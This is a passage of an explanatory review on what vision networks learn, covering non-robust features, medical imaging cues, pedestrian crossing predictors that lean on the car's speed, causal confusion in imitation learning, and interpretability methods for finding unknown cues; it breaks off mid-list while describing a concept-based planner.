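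Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, tested whether robust and non-robust features stay useful across different ways of learning. They trained networks on images that contained only one kind of feature, using ordinary training with labels and three methods that learn from images without labels. They then divided each accuracy by the accuracy that the same method reached with the original images. The lowest ratios on CIFAR-10 were 0.79 for robust features and 0.31 for non-robust features, and on Tiny-ImageNet they were 0.67 and 0.13. They conclude that non-robust features are more like shortcuts specific to one way of learning than generally useful features.

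This weakens the claim that non-robust features capture something essential about cats. It is less reassuring for crossing prediction, because engineers normally train crossing predictors with labels, and non-robust features worked when networks were trained that way.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, look for the cause of adversarial examples inside the network, in superposition. A network in superposition represents more features than it has dimensions, so activating one feature slightly activates others. An attacker can slightly change many unrelated features at once until their side effects add up to a large error. In small artificial networks that represented 100 features with 20 units, increasing superposition made the networks easier to fool, and training them to resist attacks reduced superposition. In ResNet18, a real image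 network, they could test only whether training against attacks reduces superposition, and they had to measure superposition indirectly.

Superposition explains part of the strangeness as an effect of how the network processes images, but the alterations may still carry real information. Gorton and Lewis suggest that networks can learn from the mislabelled images because the alterations mix pieces of useful features.

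Attacks may exploit two kinds of weakness. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) separate alterations that exploit predictive patterns in the data from those that exploit a blind spot of one network. They trained four more copies of the attacked network from different random starting points and checked whether the altered image also changed the copies' answers. A sizeable share of the weakest attacks exploited blind spots, while stronger attacks mostly exploited patterns that the copies had also learned. They then compared ordinary attacks with attacks designed not to fool other copies. After random crops, flips, rotations and colour changes, about 95% of the ordinary attacks still produced the wrong answer, while about 86% of those designed not to fool other copies reverted to the correct one.

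Retraining a crossing predictor from new random weights would be an easy first check on a suspected cue, since a quirk of one network should disappear. If the retrained network also uses the cue, the cue could still be a shortcut in the training data or an artefact of the design, both of which the two networks share.

Engineers could try to remove non-robust features through adversarial training, which means training on altered inputs. Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, studied this in artificial networks with 70 weak features and 30 strong ones that had 30 times the amplitude. Adversarial training made the networks drop exactly the 70 weak features at every setting, including two at which ordinary training kept all 100. The design made this outcome likely, because a small alteration easily masks a weak signal. But the result suggests a plausible drawback for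 crossing prediction, where some real cues are weak. A network that has learned to ignore changes of a few pixels might also ignore a lean that covers only a few pixels.

### Two cases from medicine

In two well-documented cases from medical imaging, networks detected something in images that doctors had not known how to detect. In both cases, researchers then tried to find out what the networks were using.

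Poplin and colleagues (2017), in *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, used data from 284,335 patients to train networks that predict traits including age, blood pressure and smoking from photographs of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. Most surprisingly, the networks also predicted sex, with an AUC of 0.97.

*Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans* (Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues, 2020) reported in June 2020, three years after the original result, that nobody had yet reproduced it. *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* (Korot, Pontikos and colleagues, 2021) then reported an AUC of 0.93 after training on 175,825 photographs. The model's accuracy fell from 86.5% to 78.6% on outside data, according to the review *Comparing code-free and bespoke deep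 learning approaches in ophthalmology*. *Assessment of patient specific information in the wild on fundus photography and optical coherence tomography* (Munk, Kurmann and colleagues, 2021) reported an AUC of 0.80 on images from a mixed group of eye patients. The signal is therefore real, but its strength varies with the people and the data.

Researchers first tried to explain the predictions by finding which parts of the image mattered. Poplin and colleagues reported that their networks used different parts of the eye for different predictions, such as the optic disc (where the nerve leaves the eye) or the blood vessels. For predicting sex, the review lists the fovea, the centre of sharp vision, as important in Korot and colleagues' model, and features of the optic disc as important in Munk and colleagues' model. Knowing which part matters narrows the search, but it doesn't show how that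 part differs between men and women.

*Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters in elementary school students* summarises work by other researchers, who started from measurements that doctors already had names for. In young adults, a simple statistical model identified sex from the shape of the optic disc, the course of the vessels and the colour around the disc, with an AUC of 0.78. Women's discs were more oval, their retinas had higher green and blue intensities, and one artery ran closer to the fovea.

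People can therefore describe part of the difference, although none of these measurements had been an obvious sign of sex. Part of it still seems to be unexplained, but we can't calculate how much by subtracting 0.78 from 0.97, because the two figures come from different groups of people. The later paper *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking in the Kumejima study* still describes the features behind the networks' predictions as elusive, even after heat maps and quantitative analysis.

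The second case is *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*. Gichoya and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' recorded race from X-rays and other scans. Recorded race is usually the category patients choose for themselves, and clinical experts can't identify it from scans by eye. On X-rays, the networks reached AUCs of 0.91 to 0.99, including on data from other hospitals.

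Gichoya and colleagues then tested possible explanations one by one. Body mass index alone predicted recorded race with an AUC of only 0.55, and the pattern of diseases reached 0.61. They also removed parts of the body from the images and filtered out coarse or fine detail, and the networks could still predict race. The information was apparently spread over the whole image, so removing any one part left enough elsewhere.

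Testing explanations one at a time can miss factors that predict little alone but may predict more together, as in the two-sign example. Some of the signal may also come from how hospitals take and process the images. *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (Lotter, 2024) found that technical settings affected the networks' predictions in two large datasets. Buckner would call that part of the signal an artefact. JAAD carries a similar risk because different places were filmed with different cameras.

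### The pedestrian behind the bus

Dmitri Dolgov of Waymo described the best-known example from driving to John Collison in March 2026, in Cheeky Pint's *The 20-year journey to fully autonomous cars with Dmitri Dolgov of Waymo*. A Waymo car was waiting at a red light in San Francisco when a bus drove across the junction and stopped, partly blocking the car's lane. When the light turned green, the car started to edge round the bus. It then detected a pedestrian on the far side of the bus, slowed down and swung wider. A moment later, a pedestrian appeared.

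Dolgov told Cheeky Pint that he couldn't believe the log at first and wondered whether the detection was noise or coincidence. Radar should not pass through a metal bus, and reflections and passengers blocked the view through its windows. He said the detection came from lidar pulses, sent from around the edge of the car, that had bounced under the bus and returned a faint, very noisy trace of the person's moving feet. The models detected a pedestrian from that trace and predicted what the person would do.

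If this account is right, it is a good example of a learned cue. Dolgov, who has worked on the project since 2009, did not expect the system to be able to do this, so probably nobody designed a rule for feet under buses. A human driver couldn't have used the cue, because people have no lidar. But people understand it as soon as someone explains it, because moving feet are a sensible reason to expect a pedestrian. The cue can therefore be taught, though it is useful to people mainly as an explanation.

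The evidence for the account is much weaker than in the medical cases. It is a single incident, described by the person who runs the company that built the system. He did not say how engineers established that the reflections caused the detection. They could have deleted the returns from under the bus, run the recorded scene through the model again and checked whether it still detected the pedestrian. We know of no published test of this kind. Without one, other explanations remain possible. The sensors may have briefly detected the person before the bus blocked the view, or the model may have learned that people often walk out from behind stopped buses.

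In interviews, people are also more likely to mention a striking success than a false alarm. To judge how useful the cue is, we would need to know how often noise under a parked vehicle makes a car brake when no pedestrian is there.

The system doesn't always find a hidden pedestrian early. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car in Santa Monica hit a young pedestrian who suddenly came out from behind a tall SUV. Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) states that the car detected the pedestrian as soon as they began to emerge and braked from about 17 mph (27 km/h) to under 6 mph (10 km/h) before the impact. It does not mention any earlier sign of the pedestrian's feet. There may have been no usable reflection, or the models may not have recognised one.

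### No confirmed case involving pose

Nobody could see the person in the bus case, so that case doesn't show whether a driving model has learned a new cue from the posture of someone in plain view. We know of no published case in which researchers confirmed that a driving model relies on a previously unknown combination of body signs.

That is weak evidence that no such cue exists, because the search has been limited and companies publish little about what their production models rely on. Academic studies could also miss one. For example, removing all the keypoints from a model's input can show that the model relies on pose, but not which joints it combines. To confirm a new combination, researchers would have to isolate it, test it on pedestrians the model had not seen, and check that human observers weren't already using it.

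## What do crossing predictors rely on in practice?

Nobody has confirmed that a crossing predictor uses a new combination of body signs. In *Feature Importance in Pedestrian Intention Prediction*, Azarmi, Rezaei and colleagues (2024) tested how much these models use pose at all. They ran five networks of different designs, including PCPA, on PIE. All five receive the same four inputs: the pedestrian's bounding box, her pose, the car's speed, and an image crop showing her and her immediate surroundings. The test covered 892 pedestrians who were not in the training data, and 258 of them (29%) crossed.

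Each clip lasts half a second and ends when the driver and the pedestrian focus their attention on each other. The network predicts whether the pedestrian will be crossing half a second later, while the standard benchmark uses a longer gap of one to two seconds.

### Shuffling one input at a time

Azarmi and colleagues measured permutation importance. They took one input, such as pose, and exchanged it at random among the pedestrians. The network then received one woman's bounding box, image crop and car speed together with somebody else's pose, while the labels stayed where they were. A network that relies on pose should now make more mistakes. For input $i$, the importance is

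$$\mathrm{PI}_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\left(M - M_i^{(j)}\right),$$

where $M$ is the network's score on the untouched data (its accuracy, for example), $M_i^{(j)}$ is its score after the $j$-th shuffle, and $N$ is the number of shuffles. If a network is right 87% of the time before shuffling and 78% of the time afterwards, the importance is 0.09, or 9 percentage points.

Many earlier studies removed an input and trained a new network without it, which is called an ablation. Others kept the network but switched off the units that process the input, which can disrupt what later layers learned about how the inputs combine. Shuffling leaves the trained network unchanged and gives it real values from a different pedestrian.

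Shuffling an input between pedestrians can produce impossible scenes. A woman in front of a car waiting at a red light might be given the speed of a car doing 50 km/h, and someone 40 metres away might be given the bounding box of someone at 8 metres. A predictor's errors on such scenes are weak evidence of how it works on real streets, and they vary a lot from one shuffle to the next. Azarmi and colleagues therefore sorted the pedestrians into 16 overlapping contexts, by factors such as the road layout, the traffic light, the distance and what the car was doing, and shuffled only within each context.

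A drawback of this is that speed gets an importance of zero in the context of stopped cars, because every speed is zero and shuffling changes nothing. Yet the fact that the car has stopped may be the most useful information in the speed data.

### What the five networks used

Averaged over the networks and contexts, shuffling reduced accuracy as follows:

| Input | Mean loss of accuracy (percentage points) | Standard deviation | How PIE or the researchers obtained it |
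|---|---|---|---|
| Bounding box | 9.1 | 1.2 | Annotation |
| Car's speed | 5.1 | 2.1 | Log from the car |
| Image crop | 4.7 | 0.7 | Camera |
| Pose | 1.3 | 0.5 | Estimated from the image by software |

The bounding box mattered most and pose least in all five networks. Because the networks differ in design, this ranking is unlikely to be an artifact of one design. But all five were trained on the same Toronto recordings, so the box and the speed may not predict crossing equally well elsewhere.

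Shuffling the box scrambles its position, size and movement together, so the 9.1 points may come from sensible information, such as a person walking towards the road, as well as from shortcuts, such as the small boxes of distant bystanders. A box's movement can also mislead a model. *TrajFusionNet* (Landry and Akhloufi, 2025) describes a case in which the car was turning at a junction, so a pedestrian walking along the roadside drifted sideways across the image, as a crossing pedestrian would. The paper's model, also called TrajFusionNet, wrongly predicted a crossing.

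PIE's annotated boxes also gave the box input an advantage it would not have in a car, because they cover the pedestrian's whole body even when something hides part of it. A car has to rely on a detector, which makes errors, so the gap between the box and the other inputs might be smaller in practice.

### The driver's judgement in the car's speed

Azarmi and colleagues report that a model given only the car's speed, and no information about the pedestrian, reached an AUC of 0.83. They list lower AUCs on PIE, from 0.75 to 0.80, for three of the five full networks, but those scores come from earlier papers, so the comparison is rough.

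The car's speed can predict what a pedestrian does because a person was driving:

1. A woman walks up to the kerb, and the driver judges that she is about to cross.
2. The driver brakes.
3. The car logs its falling speed.
4. The woman crosses, and an annotator labels her as crossing.
5. During training, the network learns to predict crossing when the speed falls.

The car's speed reflects the driver's judgement of the pedestrian, which may rest on her gait, gaze or anything else the driver noticed. According to Azarmi and colleagues, the model seems to learn the driver's behaviour rather than the pedestrian's.

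To check how much the full networks depend on this, they exchanged speeds between contexts. When they took cases of crossing pedestrians and slowing cars and inserted speeds from cars that held a constant speed, AUC fell by 12.8 points. When they did the reverse, giving slowing speeds to cases where nobody crossed and the car had held its speed, AUC fell by 7.8 points. (AUC compares people who cross with people who don't, so both sets must have contained some of each.)

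The exchange shows that the networks use speed, but not that they use it only as a shortcut. A pedestrian may cross because the car has slowed, and a red light may both stop the car and let her cross. Both links should also hold for a self-driving car that slows down and obeys traffic lights. Only the link through the driver's anticipation is lost without a human driver, and the recordings don't show how much of the 0.83 comes from it.

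### People who cross while the car accelerates

A predictor that depends on the driver's anticipation should do worst when the driver did not anticipate the crossing. PIE contains a few cases that look like this. Of the 216 pedestrians recorded while the car was accelerating, 17 (8%) crossed. A network that treats acceleration as a sign that nobody will cross is right about the other 199 but misses these 17, whom the car might hit.

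Azarmi and colleagues report accuracies for these 17 people and for three other dangerous groups. Everyone in the groups crossed, so accuracy is simply the share of crossings that a network predicted, and we can convert it into numbers of people:

| Situation | People who crossed | Predicted by the worst network | Predicted by the best network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car accelerating | 17 | 2 (12%) | 7 (41%) |
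| Between junctions, within 15 metres | 6 | 1 (17%) | 3 (50%) |
| Green light for the car | 28 | 6 (21%) | 13 (46%) |
| Between junctions, no zebra crossing, car at constant speed | 8 | 2 (25%) | 3 (38%) |

PCPA did best in the first group, with 7 of 17. The TrajFusionNet paper lists a recall of 0.89 for PCPA on PIE as a whole at the benchmark's longer horizon.

These samples are too small to rank the networks. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 18% to 67% for a network that finds 7 of 17 people, and from about 1% to 36% for one that finds 2. Still, the results suggest that all five networks have trouble with such cases, since none predicted more than half of the crossings in any group.

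The speed shortcut would explain these failures, but they could have other causes. In all 28 green-light cases, the car was turning into the road that the pedestrian was crossing, and Azarmi and colleagues suggest that information about the car's heading would help there. Crossings in front of an accelerating car are also rare in the training data, and networks tend to do badly on rare cases whatever inputs they use.

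### When the prediction sets the speed

In a self-driving car, the planner may slow down because the predictor expects a crossing. If the predictor also uses the car's speed, its output affects its own input a moment later.

As an invented example, suppose a model predicts a 35% chance that a pedestrian will cross if the car holds its speed and a 65% chance if the car is slowing, and the car brakes when the prediction is above 50%. If the car approaches at a steady speed, the prediction is 35%, so the car keeps going and the prediction stays at 35%. If the car has just slowed for a speed bump, the prediction is 65% even though the pedestrian is doing the same thing, so the car continues to brake and the prediction stays at 65%.

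A human driver brakes on seeing the pedestrian. In a self-driving car, some other cue in the predictor's input has to push the crossing probability over the threshold for braking, and training put less pressure on a network to learn such cues if it could rely on the car's speed. Retraining on the self-driving car's own recordings would not necessarily help, because the recorded speeds would reflect the previous predictor's output.

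TrajFusionNet forecasts the pedestrian's bounding boxes and the car's speed for the next two seconds, then uses both forecasts to predict whether the pedestrian will cross. On recordings of human driving, the speed forecast is partly a forecast of when the driver will brake. In a self-driving car, the future speed would depend partly on how the planner reacts to the crossing prediction, which the model makes only after it has forecast the speed.

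It is still unclear whether this feedback between prediction and speed causes trouble in real cars. Azarmi and colleagues used only recordings, where the prediction can't change the speed, and we know of no published test in a car that drives on its own predictions. A planner may also slow the car near a pedestrian for other reasons, such as a rule about distance, which would weaken the feedback.

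### Causal confusion

Researchers have studied a closely related problem in imitation learning, where a network learns to copy what an expert did in recorded situations. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates the problem with two networks that learn to drive from video. The first network's video shows the road and the dashboard, which has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. The second network gets the same video with the dashboard covered. In the recordings, the driver is usually still braking whenever the light is on, so the first network learns to brake when the light is on. On the road it never starts braking, because the light stays off until the car brakes.

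The first network shows causal confusion, since it treats an effect of braking as the cause. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) describes the real hazard as a hidden common cause of the braking and the light. In PIE, whatever the driver noticed about the pedestrian plays much the same role, since it made the driver brake and also preceded the crossing.

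The dashboard is a thought experiment, but de Haan and colleagues also ran real ones. They trained networks to play simple video games from recorded play, and for some of the networks they printed the player's previous move in a corner of the screen. In Pong, these networks predicted the recorded moves better than networks without the extra information, and then played worse. A result that they reproduce from earlier work shows the same pattern for driving in a realistic video game:

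| Network's input | Error on held-out recordings (perplexity) | Distance driven | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road view and the car's past path | 0.83 | 145 | 6.5 |
| Road view only | 0.99 | 269 | 3.4 |

The car's past path contains traces of the driver's recent actions, so a network can score well by repeating the last one. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this the copycat problem. Azarmi and colleagues gave their networks the car's speed over fifteen frames, which also reflects how the driver had just used the pedals.

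Testing on held-out recordings doesn't expose causal confusion, because they come from the same kind of driver as the training recordings and the misleading link still holds. The link breaks only once the network's own actions determine what it sees next. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) likewise describes confused networks as having low error on recorded data but performing poorly once they act. A high AUC on PIE is therefore weak evidence that a predictor will work in a car whose speed depends on its predictions.

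The comparison is inexact because an imitator predicts the driver's action, while a crossing predictor predicts the pedestrian's. The car's speed does influence whether the pedestrian crosses, so removing speed altogether could discard a real cue along with the shortcut.

De Haan and colleagues propose a way to choose which inputs to keep. They train one network with random subsets of its inputs hidden, so that it can work with any subset, then let it act with different subsets and keep the subset that performs best. With $n$ inputs there are $2^n$ subsets, so the four inputs of a crossing predictor would give 16. Researchers could test all 16 in a simulator where the prediction controls the brakes, provided the simulated pedestrians react to the car as real ones do.

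### Distance instead of speed

Azarmi and colleagues tried to keep the useful part of the speed while hiding the driver's behaviour. They replaced the speed with the rate at which the distance between the car and the pedestrian changes:

$$\Delta_P = \frac{\delta_{t_0} - \delta_{t_n}}{dt},$$

where $\delta_{t_0}$ and $\delta_{t_n}$ are the distances at the start and end of an interval, and $dt$ is its length in frames. PIE doesn't record distances, so they estimated them from the video.

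Three of the networks performed no better when trained with this input. At the best interval for each network, the AUCs were 0.74, 0.76 and 0.81, compared with the 0.75, 0.79 and 0.86 reported for the same designs with speed. But the networks became less sensitive to exchanges between contexts, which lowered AUC by 6.9 points instead of 12.8 in the crossing cases and by 4.8 instead of 7.8 in the non-crossing cases.

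It is not surprising that much of the dependence survived. If a woman stands still 30 metres ahead of the car and 3 metres to the side, the distance to her shrinks at

$$v \cdot \frac{30}{\sqrt{30^2 + 3^2}} \approx 0.995\,v,$$

where $v$ is the car's speed. For a pedestrian at the kerb, then, the new input is nearly the same as the old one, apart from errors in the estimated distance.

A network can also estimate the car's speed from how quickly the bounding box grows. With the 60-degree camera from the earlier example, a person who is about 140 pixels high at 20 metres grows within half a second to about 217 pixels if the car is doing 50 km/h, but only to about 164 if it is doing 20 km/h. This may be one reason TrajFusionNet kept most of its performance on PIE when its developers retrained it without speed as an input. Its accuracy fell from 92% to 88%, and its AUC from 0.91 to 0.86. Because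 networks can get speed information from the box, the 5.1 points for speed may also understate how much the five networks depend on the car's motion.

### Does pose help?

Azarmi and colleagues point out that the low score for pose contradicts several earlier studies. One of these, *Is the Pedestrian going to Cross?* (Fang and López, 2018), used JAAD. It calculated 396 distances and angles per frame from nine joints in the shoulders and legs, and passed them to a random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees. With 14 frames, the classifier was right 88% of the time on a test set in which half of the cases were crossings. The same classifier reached only 70% with general image features from a detection network instead of pose, and 87% with both.

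This is good evidence that pose shows what a person is doing, but weaker evidence that it predicts what they will do next, because each clip's label described its last frame, so many of the "crossing" pedestrians were already crossing. When people standing at the kerb began to move, the classifier reliably recognised it only about 8 frames (a quarter of a second) later. Fang and López also compared pose only with image features, not with the bounding box or the car's speed, which matter more than the image crop in Azarmi and colleagues' results.

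Wang and Papanikolopoulos (2019), in *Estimating Pedestrian Crossing States Based on Single 2D Body Pose*, used the same nine joints from a single frame. Their small network distinguished people who were crossing, standing, or walking along the road with 81% accuracy. They then ran it on 87 short sequences in which a pedestrian's state changed. In 41 of them, the network recognised the new state before the annotated moment of change. They suggest that it detects preparatory poses that people can barely perceive.

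That would be a learned cue, and it is physically possible, since a person's body starts to lean well before her heel leaves the ground. But the sequences began only five frames before the change, so an annotator who marked the change a few frames late would produce the same result. All 87 sequences also contained a change, so they can't be used to measure how often the network predicts a change that doesn't happen. Some of its errors on single images involved people who stood in an unbalanced, ready-to-walk posture or shuffled their feet on the spot. Wang and Papanikolopoulos did not ask people to judge the same frames, so the claim that people would miss the cue is a conjecture.

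Pose may be most useful when a predictor has seen little of a pedestrian's movement. In *Robots That Can See*, Salzmann, Chiang and colleagues (2023) predicted where people would walk around a robot in places such as homes and offices. People who had only just come into view accounted for much of the error, and three-dimensional pose reduced it. The study did not test crossing prediction, but pose could also help with a pedestrian who steps out from behind a parked van, because a single frame shows which way she is facing before the car has any record of her movement.

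More recent papers leave the question open. The direct test would be to train the same network with and without pose, but their ablations change other parts of the model:

- Li and Müller (2025), in *ACIT*, leave pose out entirely. They report accuracies of 70% on JAAD-beh and 89% on JAAD-all, which equal or beat every model in their comparison, including several that use pose.
- Rahman, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Cross-Modal Fusion with Sparse Attention for Pedestrian Crossing Intention Prediction*, include pose and report 73% or 74% on JAAD-beh (their tables differ) and 91% on JAAD-all. Their model also adds depth maps and differs from ACIT in many other ways, and every version in their ablation keeps the pose.
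- TrajFusionNet does without pose and equals the best accuracy on PIE in its comparison, at 92%. The best AUC there, 0.94 against TrajFusionNet's 0.91, belongs to PedAST-GCN, a model that combines pose with boxes and speed.

### Why a useful signal can get a low score

The results of Azarmi and colleagues and those of Fang and López are compatible. One difference between the studies is the quality of the pose data. Fang and López trained their classifier only on unobstructed pedestrians whose boxes were at least 60 pixels wide. If a walking person is about 0.7 metres wide from the side, a box that wide means the person is within about 20 metres of the camera in our example. Of the 892 pedestrians in the study by Azarmi and colleagues, about 830 were more than 15 metres away, including 291 beyond 30 metres. Azarmi and colleagues attribute the low score partly to pose estimates that become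 unreliable when people are distant or partly hidden.

Their results for stopped cars fit this explanation. Shuffling pose in those cases lowered one network's score by 3.4 points, well above the overall average of 1.3. A steady camera probably gives cleaner poses. However, speed also gives no useful information when every car is stopped, so the network may have relied more on its other inputs.

The inputs also overlap. An image crop shows whether someone is walking, and so does the bounding box, which widens and narrows with each stride. Suppose that half of all pedestrians are walking, that 80% of them cross, and that 20% of the others do. A network that detects walking from the image crop and doesn't use the pose is right 80% of the time. Shuffling the pose doesn't change its accuracy, so pose has an importance of zero, but a network trained on the pose alone would also be right 80% of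 the time. Permutation importance measures how much one trained network relies on an input, and the input can contain much more information than that network uses. As with the masked videos of Schmidt and Färber, changing several inputs together would help to separate unused information from shared information.

Finally, although these clips end closer to the outcome than those of the standard benchmark, they also contain little of the preparation for a first step. Even if a pedestrian lifts her heel half a second after the clip ends, her body has moved only about 6 millimetres by the last frame, or half a pixel at 20 metres. The 1.3 points that pose adds therefore come mostly from information about walking, standing and facing the road, not from the lean before a first step.

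## How can an unknown cue be found inside a trained model?

Azarmi and colleagues could rank only the four inputs their networks received, so pose got a single score for all its joints and movements. A researcher could instead shuffle individual measurements, such as the forward lean of the trunk, but would first have to think of measuring them.

Even a list that contains the right measurements may not reveal the cue. In the earlier example of two signs, people who either lean or turn their heads, but not both, are the most likely to step out. Shuffling either the lean or the head turn lowers a network's AUC from 0.74 to 0.5, so the two signs rank as equally important. The ranking would be the same if people with both signs or neither were the most likely to step out.

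### Saliency and attention maps

A saliency map takes a trained model and one input, and gives each pixel a score for its effect on the output. The simplest version uses the gradient,

$$s_i = \left|\frac{\partial \hat{y}}{\partial x_i}\right|,$$

where $x_i$ is the brightness of pixel $i$ and $\hat{y}$ is the predicted probability of crossing. The score is high where a slight change in brightness would change the prediction most. Attention maps are cheaper to make. Models with an attention step already compute weights for parts of the image, and researchers draw those weights over the picture.

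Motzkus and Bernhard (2026) point out in *Driving the Wrong Way* that saliency maps show where in the input a model focuses, but not what it has learned to represent. If a map highlights a pedestrian's back foot, the network may be using the angle of the foot, the rising heel, the shadow underneath or the edge of the kerb behind it. A map that highlights the head and trunk would look ordinary even if the network combined them in a way that no person does.

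In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations help a user find a shortcut that she doesn't already suspect. They planted artefacts, such as a blurred background, in training images, so they knew which models relied on the artefacts. Saliency maps, concept-based explanations and rankings of influential training images did not reliably expose them. Artefacts that people can't see were especially hard to find. Saliency maps also suggested that models relied on artefacts they did not use.

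*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may detect unknown shortcuts, and proposes a score for comparing kinds of explanation. But these evaluations use models with planted artefacts, while someone searching a crossing predictor for an unknown cue has no known answer to check against. Explanations computed after training also often contradict each other, according to lecture slides from the University of Cambridge's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

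### Probes for chosen concepts

A probe tests whether a layer of a network carries information about a particular concept. Researchers record the layer's activations $h$ (the numbers it outputs) for many labelled clips. They then fit a simple classifier, such as

$$p = \sigma(w^\top h + b),$$

to predict whether, say, the pedestrian's head is turned. Here $\sigma$ squashes any number into the range from 0 to 1. If the classifier works on new clips, the layer carries the information.

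A probe may find information in a layer that the network doesn't use. For example, the layer could carry enough information to identify the colour of a coat, even if that colour has no effect on the prediction. Clips from one drive also look alike, so a probe can score well by recognising the drive instead of the concept. Motzkus and Bernhard guard against this by testing their probes on entire drives that they kept out of the fitting, and by subtracting a penalty if another probe can identify the scenario. The main limitation for finding an unknown cue is that a probe can only test for a concept that somebody has already chosen and labelled examples of.

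### Sparse autoencoders

Because of superposition, a single unit in a network often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate them. It takes activations from many scenes, without labels, and learns a dictionary of features such that a few of them add up to each activation:

$$x \approx Dz.$$

The activation $x$ has $d$ numbers, the dictionary $D$ has more than $d$ columns, and only a few entries of $z$ are above zero. Training keeps $\|x - Dz\|^2$ small. This produces a list of features and the strength of each one in every scene. Researchers then try to name a feature by looking at the scenes where it is strongest.

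In *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026) applied this to a planner that receives an image from one front camera, the car's recent motion and a route instruction (left, right or straight on). The planner summarises each scene as 384 numbers. Features that tended to be active in the same scenes formed four groups, which corresponded to left turns, right turns, slow straight driving and fast straight driving. A scene's most active group matched its route instruction in 98.3% of cases.

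That is not very surprising, because the planner receives the route instruction as an input. To measure how much the features depend on the image, Gagvani and colleagues ran 9,000 images with every combination of three routes and two recent motions. The image alone accounted for 14.3% of the variation in the features, and its interactions with the other inputs accounted for another 18.5%. The remaining two thirds came from the route and the car's motion. An autoencoder mostly learns to represent whatever changes the activations most, so it could easily miss one pedestrian's slight lean.

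The strength of the method is that researchers can change a feature and run the rest of the network again. Gagvani and colleagues raised and lowered single features, and the planner's braking, curvature and sideways position changed steadily and predictably. Motzkus and Bernhard replaced a feature's value $z_i$ with its average $\bar{z}_i$ over the dataset and measured the effect on the model's output $f$:

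$$I_i = \mathbb{E}_z\left[\,\left|f(z) - f\big(z^{(i \leftarrow \bar{z}_i)}\big)\right|\,\right].$$

Suppressing features that the researchers had linked to errors also improved scores for avoiding collisions, staying on the road and obeying traffic lights. These interventions show that the features influence the model's decisions, but not that the researchers named them correctly.

A feature is hard to name because the scenes that activate it most strongly usually have several things in common. If they all show someone leaning at a kerb beside a parked van, the feature may respond to the lean, the van or both. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) therefore treats a feature's interpretation as a hypothesis that researchers should check with controlled experiments.

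An unfamiliar cue is particularly easy to miss at this stage. For example, a feature might be strong when a person either leans or turns their head, but not both. The clips where it is strong would look like two unrelated groups, and a researcher might discard the feature as a failure of the autoencoder.

### What correct predictions share with false alarms

Zheng, Ye and Zhang (2025), in *ShortcutProbe*, search for shortcuts automatically. Their method needs a trained model and a set of new examples with correct answers, but no list of suspected shortcuts. Applied to predictions of crossing, it would work like this:

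1. Collect pedestrians for whom the model confidently predicts a crossing, including some who cross and some who don't.
2. Record the embedding $v$ of each one, which is the list of numbers that enters the model's last layer.
3. Find a few directions, the columns of a matrix $A$, that are enough to produce the prediction. The last layer should still predict a crossing in both groups when it receives only the projection $A(A^\top A)^{-1}A^\top v$, and this projection should stay close to $v$.
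4. Retrain the last layer to answer correctly from the full embedding but not from the projection.

The same steps apply to pedestrians the model predicts will not cross. The directions have no names. Zheng and colleagues regard this as a strength because it lets the method capture shortcuts that are hard to describe, such as reliance on certain pixels. To turn a direction into a hypothesis about pedestrians, a researcher still has to look at the clips that score highest on it.

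The search also depends on the model's mistakes. If the texture of one camera's images predicts crossing as well in the new examples as in the training data, it causes few errors for the method to use.

In forecasting, a good cue can lead to a wrong prediction because a pedestrian can change her mind. If 90% of the people who lean in a certain way cross, the other 10% produce false alarms that share the lean with the correct predictions. The method could therefore mark the lean as a shortcut, and retraining would then weaken a useful cue. This problem doesn't arise with bird photographs, one of the paper's examples, where a model that mistakes a land bird for a waterbird because of the water behind it has used a bad cue.

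### Editing a pose until the prediction flips

A counterfactual edit is the smallest change to one case that reverses the prediction. For a pose sequence $x$ that the model $f$ gives a crossing probability above 0.5, the search is

$$\min_{\delta}\ \|\delta\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+\delta) < 0.5 \ \text{ and } \ x+\delta \in \mathcal{B},$$

where $\mathcal{B}$ contains the movements that a human body can make. The result is a second pose sequence, and comparing it with the first shows which joints had to move.

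Without the restriction to $\mathcal{B}$, the search would mostly find adversarial examples. Suppose a model adds up a clip's 576 keypoint coordinates with weights of equal size, and shifting one coordinate by 30 pixels flips the prediction. Shifting all 576 by about 0.05 pixels each, in the right directions, would also flip it, even though the posture would barely change. Researchers can exclude most such edits by keeping the limbs at a constant length, the joints within their natural range and the movement smooth from frame to frame.

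The edited pose also has to match the model's other inputs. PCPA receives both a pose and an image crop, so if only the pose is edited, the crop still shows the old posture. Editing the image avoids this mismatch. Gagvani and colleagues had a vision-language model write edits that suited each scene, and an image-editing model made them. They kept the car's motion and route the same, and found features that responded consistently to changed traffic lights and stop signs. Tilting a pedestrian's torso by a few pixels is a much finer edit, and the editing model may also alter the texture or lighting around the person. Redrawing the person in the original pose would show how much of the effect comes from the editing itself.

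### A planner that has to use named concepts

Researchers at MIT and Motional, a company that develops self-driving cars, took a different approach and made a planner act on concepts that people had chosen. Kenny, Tomov, Shah and their colleagues published the method, called Concept-Wrapper Network or CW-Net, in *Nature*, in September 2026. MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* describes the design:

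1. The planner's first layers summarise the data from the cameras and lidar.
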